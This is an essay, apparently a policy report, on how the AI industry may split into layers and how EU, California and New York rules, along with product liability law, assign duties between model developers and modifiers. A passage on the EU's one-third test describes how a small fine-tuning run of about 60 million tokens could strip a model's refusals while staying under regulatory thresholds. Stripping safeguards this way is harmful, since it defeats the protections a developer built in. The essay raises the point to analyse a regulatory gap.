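The oldest argument for integration is that one company can design the model, the chip and the training software together. For example, a developer that knows its chip can choose a model size that fits the chip's memory. Google does this with TPUs, and OpenAI hopes to do the same with Jalapeño. This seems to involve what Monteverde calls unstructured technical dialog, though separate companies can manage that if they work as closely as Cursor and Fireworks did.

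Usage data also favors developers that own the application, because they can see where their models fail and train the next ones on those cases, subject to what users have agreed to. SpaceX cited such data as one reason for buying Cursor. A neutral supplier has to give up this data. Thinking Machines promises not to train on customers' content, which wins their trust but deprives it of the feedback that improves its rivals' models. TSMC faced no such trade-off because it could improve its manufacturing with every wafer without copying any customer's design. A model foundry could similarly improve its training methods, but it could not learn its clients' subject matter.

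Base models are replaced quickly, which makes the finances harder. Inkling-Small, a smaller version that Thinking Machines previewed in July, scored 13 on the Artificial Analysis intelligence index. Less than four months later, its successor scored 31, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a report in Chinese. The successor is also larger, so the gain did not come from better methods alone. On an investment analysis task, the new model needed 75 fine-tuning steps to reach the level that the old one had reached after 200. A client that had paid for the longer training could now match its result with much less.

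As a rough calculation, suppose a foundry's base model costs $1 billion to train and 1,000 clients share the cost. If the model lasts three years, each client pays about $330,000 a year. If the foundry has to replace it every four months, each pays $3 million a year. At Prime Intellect's average of $17,000 per customer, the foundry would need about 180,000 customers just to cover the $3 billion a year in training costs. Chipmakers also had to keep building new factories, but an old factory could go on making simpler chips for years, while an old base model is worth much less once a better one is free to download.

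Leading developers are also building their own applications, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. Fox and Barabander see this as an opening for neutral suppliers, because a company is unlikely to hand its most valuable data to a firm that may compete with it. But this move could equally leave no room for independent applications, if other developers undercut them as Anthropic appears to have undercut Cursor.

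AI that speeds up AI research could become the strongest reason to keep everything in one firm. A developer could use its best model to design the next one before selling access to anybody, and each round would widen its lead. The public examples so far are more open. Prime Intellect used over 2,000 agents running on GLM-5.3, another company's model, to rewrite its coding agent in two weeks. Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a small Qwen model in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426, reducing its prediction error on unseen data by about 15%. Sharma and Abid (2026), in *The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself*, used an agent to build a small model for rewriting image prompts, with $16 of computing. Agents like these make fine-tuning cheaper for everyone, which favors a split. The argument for integration holds only if outsiders can't use the strongest models, or can use them only after a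 delay.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

A foundry has to process every wafer, so each copy costs nearly as much as the first, while copying a weights file costs almost nothing. A foundry can therefore charge each customer for what it produces and stop production if the customer does not pay. A developer that publishes its weights can do neither, so it has to earn money another way. Alibaba charges for running Qwen in its cloud, Thinking Machines charges for training time, and Moonshot asked for its name on the product.

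Hosting resembles a chip factory more closely than base training does, because every answer takes machine time and a host with idle GPUs loses money. This may help explain why hosting has attracted specialists so quickly. It also means that a model foundry would have to keep its weights secret to charge for them, as Fox and Barabander recognise when they ask whether weights can stay open. But a client of such a foundry could not move its finished model to another supplier. A chip designer that leaves TSMC faces an expensive redesign but still owns its design, whereas a client with only a licence would keep just its data and tests and have to start again from a different base.

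Chips are also specified more precisely than fine-tuned models. A factory tries to make exactly the pattern on the mask, and software can check that pattern against the design before anyone makes a chip. Fine-tuning changes a model in ways that nobody has specified. When Thomson Reuters first tried simple fine-tuning on commercial models, the models improved at the target tasks and got worse at others. The company noticed because its evaluations covered both. A client without such tests might accept a model that was better at contracts and worse at arithmetic. If something later went wrong, the base model's maker could say that its model did not behave that way before fine-tuning, and the foundry could say that it had only followed the client's instructions.

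The chip and AI industries divide responsibility differently even where they divide the work similarly. A chip designer is responsible for the pattern and the foundry for reproducing it, but there is no complete pattern to compare an AI model with.

### What formal models find about merging

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* analyses mergers between a developer and a deployer, weighing the licence fee that a merger removes against the deployer's loss of choice between models. In the first of two periods, one developer sells access to one deployer, which spends money adapting the model to its application. The deployer learns how the model behaves, so adapting models from the same family costs less in the second period. A rival developer then enters with a low licence fee. The deployer can switch, and whatever the first developer has published about its model makes switching cheaper.

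The result depends on how much the deployer learns. In the paper's illustrative example, if it learns nothing, a merger doubles its first-period effort from about 3.1 to 6.3 units, which improves the application for users. In the second period its effort stays at 6.3, whereas an independent deployer would have switched to the rival and put in 14.1. Users gain over the two periods only if first-period experience reduces the cost of adapting the model by more than about 52%. The firms' combined profit rises once the saving passes about 44%, so between those figures they would want to merge even though users would be worse off.

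Several assumptions limit how well the analysis applies to real companies. It has only one deployer, which considers only its current profit when deciding how much to adapt the model. The developer chooses between two fees. Most importantly, both developers' base models are equally capable and neither improves. In a market where a score can go from 13 to 31 in four months, tying an application to one developer could be much more costly than the analysis allows, or much more profitable if that developer pulls ahead. In an extension, the merged firm can use the rival's model for part of its work, as SpaceX's editor does, and merging does less harm.

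*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* studies regulation using a model of one provider and two competing firms that fine-tune on the provider's machines. In this model, as computing gets cheaper, the provider's profit rises, but the two firms' profits may fall. Cheaper GPUs would therefore not necessarily help independent application companies in Cursor's position survive.

### Three ways the industry could settle

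The best record of the industry's earlier structure is a map Aguirre published in May 2024, when "frontier" meant models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It placed Alphabet, Google's parent, at the frontier in chip design, cloud computing and AI models, Amazon only in cloud computing, and Anthropic only in models. Aguirre found that firms came to dominate single layers mainly by growing rather than by buying competitors. Anthropic still specializes in models, but OpenAI has since designed a chip, and SpaceX has put all four layers under one owner, partly by buying Cursor.

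An integrated industry would have a few firms like Google and SpaceX, each with its own data centres, models and applications. Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark's weights private and the developers' moves into coding tools are evidence for integration. The formal analysis also supports it if deployers learn a lot about one family of models. The main evidence against integration is the cost of hardware. Anthropic rents nearly all the hardware it uses, and even Google rents some GPUs from a rival.

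The industry is already partly split, and it seems most likely to stay that way for the next few years. The leading developers rent much of their computing under long contracts, do their own base training and fine-tuning, and sell both API access and finished products. In a separate market, independent companies fine-tune and host open-weight models. Thomson Reuters uses both, with its own Qwen-based model for reviewing large batches of contracts and models bought from other companies for most other work. The revenues of Modal and Prime Intellect suggest that the open-weight market can support real businesses. That market would shrink if developers stopped publishing open models or if those models fell far behind closed ones.

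In a fully layered industry, separate companies would supply computing, base models, fine-tuning, hosting and applications, and a customer could replace any of them. Tinker's four functions and the market in hosting show that the interfaces between layers are workable. Composer 2 showed that a company could build a competitive product on another firm's base model. But no neutral company has the money to keep training base models at the frontier. Antitrust authorities would also have to keep such a company independent. Aguirre recounts that Nvidia gave up trying to buy Arm, which licenses chip designs to most of the industry, after the American competition regulator objected that Nvidia could cut off its competitors.

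In the chip industry, public money paid for the interface. AI already has usable interfaces, so public money would have to go to training the base model, which costs much more. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source groups argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid lock-in. Its members would benefit from that outcome, but someone would still have to pay to train the next model.

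## Where the law separates a developer from a modifier

When one company trains a base model and another adapts and sells it, a regulator has to decide which of them is the developer. Laws in the European Union, California and New York all base this partly on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They count it differently, so the same two companies can have duties in Europe and none in California.

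### Who is a provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies wherever the firm is based and whether or not it charges for the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill in much of what the Act leaves open. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission enforces this part of it and follows its own guidelines in doing so.

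Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold does not count if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or playing chess.

A company that commissions a model from a contractor and puts it on the market under its own name is the provider. A client of the model foundry that Fox and Barabander propose would therefore be the provider of its custom model, even though the foundry trained it and kept the weights. A website that only hosts a developer's upload is not a provider. A developer can also avoid the role by clearly ruling out use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a European product, that company becomes the provider instead.

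Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give product makers the information they need to use the model safely, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements if their licence is free and open enough. The Commission accepts licences that require attribution but rejects those that restrict use above a certain number of users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires attribution only from products above a certain size, so it may or may not qualify.

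That exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers posed by the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed this threshold, and can try to show that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to this class if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

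### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when a company that changes somebody else's model becomes a provider itself. The Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats using more than a third of the computing that went into the original model as a sign of such a change.

The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because training compute rises with both model size and the amount of data. Training a large model on a million documents takes far more operations than training a small one on the same documents, so a fixed number would treat the same change differently depending on the model's size.

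A modifier often doesn't know how much compute the original developer used, and should then try to estimate it. If it cannot, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) for a base model with systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for any other general-purpose model.

A modifier that doesn't know how much computing the base model took can become a provider with much less computing than one that does. Suppose the base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the line for systemic risk. A modifier that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP before becoming a provider, 90 times as much as one that has to use the fallback. The original developer normally has to record the computing it used in the documentation it keeps for the authorities, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* does not list this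 among the things the developer must tell companies building on the model.

A modifier that the law treats as a developer has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen what such a large modification would do.

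The rule covers only modifiers that are independent of the original provider. The Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the change, so when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, the original developer would probably remain the only provider.

### Composer 2 under the one-third test

Cursor's Composer 2 is one of the few products with enough public information to apply the test. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing in the final model came from its base, Kimi K2.5, so Cursor used about three times as much as the base. The threshold is a third of the base's computing, which makes Cursor's share about nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, the reported split is 15% for the base and 85% for Cursor, which puts Cursor at 17 times the threshold.

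We can't tell from either ratio how Cursor counted its computing. Under the Commission's rules, only computing that directly updates the parameters counts for an ordinary model. For a model with systemic risk, the count is broader and includes computing used to generate private training data, even data the developer later discards. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to having the model attempt tasks, so the choice of rule could change Cursor's total a lot. But Cursor would have to leave out eight-ninths of its computing to get back down to the threshold.

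I think Cursor would have a weak case if it argued instead that Composer 2 is a narrow coding tool and not a general-purpose model, because the Commission counts code as text and Composer 2 takes open-ended instructions in ordinary language. Offering the model only inside its editor doesn't help Cursor either, since a provider that builds its own model into its own product has still put the model on the market.

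Composer 2 may even have crossed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations when its base, Kimi K2.5, had not. The total for a model built on existing weights includes the computing used to train those weights, so Composer 2's total is four times that of its base. It would pass the threshold if Kimi K2.5 had used more than 2.5 × 10^24 operations. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per token for each parameter in use. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion parameters in use, so it would have reached that level after about 13 trillion tokens. Thinking Machines trained Inkling, which has a similar total number of parameters, on 45 trillion tokens. It is therefore quite possible that Cursor had to notify the Commission, although a rule of thumb is too rough to confirm it.

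If Cursor sold Composer 2 in the EU, it would at least have had to publish a summary of the data it added. Programmers might still not have learned that the model was built on Kimi, because the documentation of a modified model goes to the authorities and to companies that build on it, and the public summary covers only the modifier's own data.

### A small change below the line

A modifier can do a lot of work without reaching the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. Thomson Reuters trained Alibaba's Qwen on another 200 billion tokens, in an effort that cost about $40 million in all. Each token takes roughly the same compute in both runs, so if Qwen was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 5 trillion, and Thomson Reuters would have used 4% of that.

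A much smaller run could change the model in the ways users care about most. Suppose a firm wants the same model to stop refusing certain requests. It writes 20,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each and trains on them three times, for a total of 60 million tokens, or about one eighty-thousandth of the allowance. The model may then help with things its developer had trained it to decline, even though the training added no new knowledge.

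The Commission's wording leaves some room to treat a small modifier as a provider. Using more than a third of the original computing is only an indication, and the underlying question is whether the change was significant for capabilities, generality or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing a dangerous model's refusals changes its systemic risk a great deal. The Commission is less flexible in its FAQ, where it tells companies that they become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computing. A small modifier that had relied on this could fairly object if the Commission then took action against it.

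The firm may still have duties as the provider of an AI system, the Act's term for a product built around a model. But if it is not a provider of the model, nobody has to reassess the risks of its modified version except, perhaps, the original developer. The Commission's reasoning about large modifications suggests that it expects developers to anticipate small ones. Developers of open-weight models would then be expected to anticipate changes they will never see, because anyone can retrain the weights in private.

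### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the grace period ended (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

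The powers are large compared with the staff who use them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, took the requests to mean that the office expects companies to have already checked whether they are covered. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The office also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. If the industry splits into layers, this channel could matter more than inspections, because those companies notice faults that the model's developer may not mention.

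The EU also amended the Act that summer through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postpones the rules for AI systems in sensitive uses to December 2027, or August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product. The amendment did not defer the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe confirms in its note *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. For the next year, then, European law requires more of the companies that make models than of those that apply them.

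The AI Office alone now generally supervises an AI system if the same provider or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model. National authorities still supervise some of these systems, such as those that law enforcement authorities provide. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part or all of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most other systems.

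A merger can move a product from one regulator to another. SpaceX now owns both Grok and the editor once called Cursor, so the AI Office would supervise the editor when it runs Grok. When it runs Claude, the model and the system come from unrelated companies, so a national authority would probably supervise it. The one-third test can also change the regulator. If Cursor was the provider of Composer 2, it made both the model and the system, so the AI Office was in charge. With a lighter fine-tune, Moonshot would have remained the model's provider and a national authority would have supervised the editor.

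### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*California SB 53*, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning counts towards the total. A company is a "frontier developer" if it trained or began to train such a model and itself used, or planned to use, that much computing on it.

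California requires all frontier developers to publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Most of the demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The state defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

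New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 aligning it with California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The thresholds in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* are identical to California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and lets its financial regulator write further rules. Large developers must also register, name their significant owners and share the cost of the new oversight office. A first violation can cost a large developer $1 million, and later ones $3 million each.

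Affiliates count towards the revenue test only if one company controls the other or a third controls both. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* warns that major investors might count as affiliates. Google's non-voting stake in Anthropic, capped at 14.99%, would probably not amount to control, but a parent company's ownership of a small AI subsidiary clearly would.

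A company that only uses, hosts, licenses or builds on other developers' models falls outside the New York Act, according to another law firm's summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's definition leads to the same result. Cursor would almost certainly have been outside too, even though it accounted for three-quarters of the computing used to train Composer 2. For that share to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, Kimi K2.5 would have needed 3.3 × 10^25 operations, or about 170 trillion tokens by the same rule of thumb, nearly four times as many as Inkling was trained on.

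California nearly adopted a rule more like Europe's. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations (just under a third of 10^26), according to a California State Assembly analysis. The governor vetoed the bill, and SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifiers.

### A frontier model without a frontier developer

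Splitting a model's training between companies can leave the model outside the state laws. Suppose firm A trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and firm B, which is unaffiliated with A, spends another 6 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and sells the result. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the product is a frontier model. But neither firm used 10^26 itself, so neither is a frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a report or notify the state of an incident. In Europe, both would be providers of a model with systemic risk, A because its base model is above 10^25 and B because it used far more than a third of A's computing.

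The table compares this with other ways of organising the work, assuming that the companies are unaffiliated and sell in all three places.

| Arrangement | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with large revenue does all the training (1.2 × 10^26) and sells the model | All the duties of a large frontier developer | Provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Firm A and firm B each do half the training, and B sells the model | Neither firm is covered | Both are providers of models with systemic risk |
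| A start-up with $200 million of revenue does all the training, and a large company sells the model | The start-up owes only the lighter duties, and the seller may owe none | The seller is the provider if it commissioned the model and sells it under its own name |
| A large developer does all the training, and another firm makes a small modification | The developer is covered and the modifier is not | The same, unless the Commission finds that the small change was significant |

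The start-up in the third row is plausible. A company can pay for a large training run with investors' money long before it has $500 million of revenue, and a neutral model foundry would probably begin that way. The penalties in the New York Act apply only to large developers, so the start-up would face no fine under them for failing to report an incident.

Regulators have some ways to address deliberate splitting. New York counts a "group of persons acting in concert" as one person, which could cover A and B if they had planned the whole model together. California's definitions have no such clause, but its law covers a company that "initiated" training, and officials might apply this to a large company that ordered a model from a start-up. They would still have to show that the large company itself used the computing. Both states add up affiliates' revenue but not their computing, so even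 two subsidiaries of the same parent could try to stay under the computing threshold.

I doubt many companies would split for this reason. The state duties mostly involve paperwork, and a $3 million fine is tiny beside Anthropic's computing bill of about $3.3 billion a month. Keeping control of fine-tuning is worth more to a company than avoiding either. More likely, companies will split for the commercial reasons that drove Cursor to Kimi, and a powerful model will fall outside the law without anyone having planned it.

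Separation also affects what a developer can report. When Governor Hochul signed the first version of the New York law in December 2025, she wrote in a memorandum that a developer reporting an incident with a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" could describe the limits of its knowledge (quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amended Act's reporting section does not repeat this, but developers will probably include such caveats anyway, because they often cannot know more.

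### Federal pressure on the state laws

Federal action could also make the two state laws unenforceable. President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In a national policy framework published later, the administration called for federal law to override state rules, including those on AI development. As of April 2026, DWT considered the California and New York laws likely targets.

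An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Overriding one takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling, and until then companies have to comply with California's law and prepare for New York's. Both states allow their agencies to accept incident reports made under a federal standard at least as strict as their own. Neither has an equivalent option for published risk plans, so a lighter federal rule would conflict most with those requirements.

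### Why operations are becoming a weaker measure

Lawmakers chose training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for those abilities. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains than larger training runs, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

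Under SB 53, the safety plan and reports cover a developer's frontier models. If Kaplan's count matches the legal one, Anthropic could have released some of the most capable models in the world without having to report on them to California. Its plan and reports would still have to cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it may cover the models that fall below California's. But after another tenfold gain in efficiency, a model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take only 10^25, the European threshold.

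When a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers, a method called distillation, the Commission also does not count the computing that went into the older model. A distilled model can therefore be more capable than its own computing total suggests. The two models can also come from different companies. For example, some of Apple's models for Siri were distilled from Google's Gemini models.

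The thresholds can change, though not quickly. The Commission can adjust the European figures and add other measures, such as benchmark scores. By January 2027, California's technology department must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers could know in advance that they were covered, and whether outsiders could verify this. A test based on abilities makes coverage hard to predict, and outsiders can't easily check a count of operations that only the developer can see.

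### Regulating the firm instead of the model

Another approach is to regulate the companies that do the most advanced work, whatever any single model cost to train. Such a law might cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on computing for AI. At its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would have passed that threshold in about nine days, while Thomson Reuters' whole project cost one twenty-fifth of it. The government would not need to work out which computing operations belonged to which model. Kaplan still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests that a firm's total remains informative even if the total for one model does not.

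Such rules also fit risks that arise inside a company, such as the theft of model weights or an AI lab's use of a model it never releases for its own research. The revenue test in SB 53 is a step in this direction, but it applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. The trigger would have to count rented computing as well as owned equipment. A law based on the value of a company's data centres would not have covered Anthropic, which rents nearly all of its hardware.

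Regulating firms works best for companies like Google or SpaceX, where one owner is responsible for every layer. When different companies own the layers, spending is divided among them, and some may fall below a spending threshold. A small firm that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model would fall below any sensible threshold. A revenue threshold has the opposite fault, because it can cover firms whose models pose little danger. Cursor had annualized revenue of about $2.6 billion before its sale, but most of that revenue doesn't indicate how dangerous its models were. It seems better to use a firm-level rule for the biggest developers and keep some test for modifications alongside it, as the Commission has done, than to rely on either alone.

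Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed federal rules for leading AI labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The labs would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and allow evaluators on their premises. The government could block training it considered too risky. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

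David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since an established company can afford evaluators more easily than a newcomer can. It is weaker if Congress were to apply the rules only to the few largest developers, because Anthropic would then be accepting burdens that its smaller competitors avoid.

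The waiting period would be the hardest part of the law to apply in a split industry. It restrains a lab that builds, uses and improves its own models. If the lab instead sold early access to a separate AI research company, that company could start building a successor at once, unless the law also applied to customers. If the developer released open weights, it could not make anyone wait, so the government would have to delay the release.

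## Who pays when several firms built the product

The European, Californian and New York laws mostly set out what developers must test, document and report. Someone injured by an AI product normally has to sue for compensation, and training compute doesn't affect the case. The claimant has to show that a defendant supplied something defective, was careless, or knowingly helped somebody else do wrong. Each is harder to show when several firms built the product.

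### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of heavy use of Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

Google did not sell the Character.AI app, so Garcia had to connect it to the harm another way. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway's order in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on whether the case could go ahead, sets out Garcia's allegations. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google, but in 2021 the company refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later.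 In May 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing, including GPUs and its own TPUs, in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal that licensed its model to Google, and Google rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that this left behind "a shell of a company".

On 21 May 2025, Conway allowed two legal theories against Google to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal case.

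One theory was that Google had supplied a component of the app. Conway held that Google had not supplied a component if the start-up merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway found these allegations sufficient to support the claim that Google had substantially participated in building its models into the app.

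The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Garcia cited Google's research on the dangers of its conversational models as evidence that it knew. On substantial help, Conway distinguished a 2023 Supreme Court case about Twitter. Twitter's services were open to everyone, including terrorists, whereas Google had fitted its cloud services to the needs of one sophisticated customer.

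Conway also held that the app was a product for those of Garcia's claims that concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in its conversations. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech that the First Amendment protects. These are one trial judge's preliminary rulings, and other courts need not follow them.

Google told Law360 that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it had not made any part of the app. *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* also quotes Garcia's lawyer, who called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying the "digital infrastructure" behind the app. The lawyer's claim goes further than the ruling, because Conway treated the computing as evidence that Google had helped integrate its models and did not call the computing itself a defective part.

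The case ended without a trial. A filing of 7 January 2026, which Dawn quotes, announced a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims". Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the settlement covered Character Technologies, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties kept the terms private, so outsiders cannot tell how Google and Character Technologies divided the cost.

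### When the supplier of a part is liable

Conway's rule on components comes from a Florida case that relies on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. Under this rule, a supplier is liable if its part was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

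A firm that sells cracked bolts is liable when a bolt snaps and somebody falls off a ladder. If the bolts are sound but the ladder maker uses too few of them, the bolt firm is not liable unless its engineers helped design the ladder. Ordinary cooperation with the ladder maker does not make it liable. Conway cited an earlier case in which a company designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court found that this was not substantial participation in fitting them to the car.

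*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, uses the law on components and raw materials to work out who should pay for harm from AI. It divides an AI system's life into programming, fine-tuning and implementation, and proposes that courts weigh each firm's expertise, when safety measures would be most efficient, where the system is in use, whether a supplier should have foreseen the use and its risks, and how much each firm contributed to the harm.

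A defect in a base model is hard to define. If a model gave the wrong dose of a common drug in every product built on it, the model itself would look defective. If it generally gave good answers but flattered vulnerable users when an app told it to play a devoted friend, its developer could argue that the model was sound and the app was at fault. That argument would be weaker if the developer had foreseen such use. Moonshot apparently took no part in building Composer 2, so a claimant would probably have to show that Kimi K2.5 was itself defective.

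A developer that fine-tunes its closed model for a client is more exposed to liability, because it could hardly deny taking part. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to avoid working closely with customers, even though doing so makes them more likely to notice problems.

A firm that fine-tunes a model and sells it under its own name is the maker of the finished product, so it is generally liable for defects in the parts as well as in its own work. A contractor such as Applied Compute, which adapts models for clients, looks more like a supplier that took part in the design. It could argue that the client chose the training data and the goal. Lawyers would then have to establish which stage produced the harmful behaviour, and Hopkins and colleagues' comparison to a blended soup suggests they often could not.

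Firms that rent out standard computing face the least liability risk. SpaceX's GPUs do the same arithmetic for every tenant, so it would be hard to call them defective because of what Claude wrote. Google's cloud services counted against it in Garcia's case because Google had allegedly tailored them and had also contributed the underlying model. Compute providers could also be sued for aiding and abetting. Monitoring what customers' models do, as Musk has suggested SpaceX might, could give a provider the knowledge of wrongdoing that this claim requires. That gives providers a reason not to monitor, which is a problem if governments want them to notice misuse.

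### Europe's new rule for software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It keeps the strict liability the EU has applied to goods since the 1980s, under which an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* notes that the law passed with little notice even though it now covers all software, including AI.

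The company that makes an AI application is liable for the whole product. The maker of a component is also liable if the component was defective and made the product defective, provided that the application's maker included it or agreed to its inclusion. Components include software and digital services that the product needs to perform its functions, so a base model that an application reaches through an API probably qualifies. It is less clear whether rented computing does, because the preamble excludes internet access and a cloud company would argue that its machines are similar.

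A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as a manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The amount of computing is irrelevant, so a 60-million-token training run that removes a model's refusals could make a firm liable as a manufacturer, even though it is far too small for the Commission's one-third test. A court would first have to decide whether an open licence that lets anyone modify the weights keeps those modifications within the developer's control.

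A modifier can escape liability by showing that the defect lies in a part that its changes did not affect. A mechanic who replaced a car's brakes could use this defence if the airbag later failed. The defence is harder for a fine-tuner to use, since fine-tuning can change behaviour that nobody meant to touch. A component maker can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions its manufacturer gave.

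When two or more firms are liable for the same damage, each owes the injured person the full amount, a rule called joint and several liability. The injured person can collect everything from whichever firm has money, and that firm can then try to recover a share from the others. Firms cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut either presumption. The insurer Zurich's *AI poses new challenge for product liability* overstates the rule by describing it as letting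 a court presume a defect whenever a company cannot explain its AI system, because the claimant still has to show that a defect is likely.

These rules would help someone in Garcia's position, who could not see which company had contributed what. But under the directive only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property or data outside professional use. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Moonshot publishes its weights for free, but partly to promote a business, so a court would have to decide whether the exemption applies.

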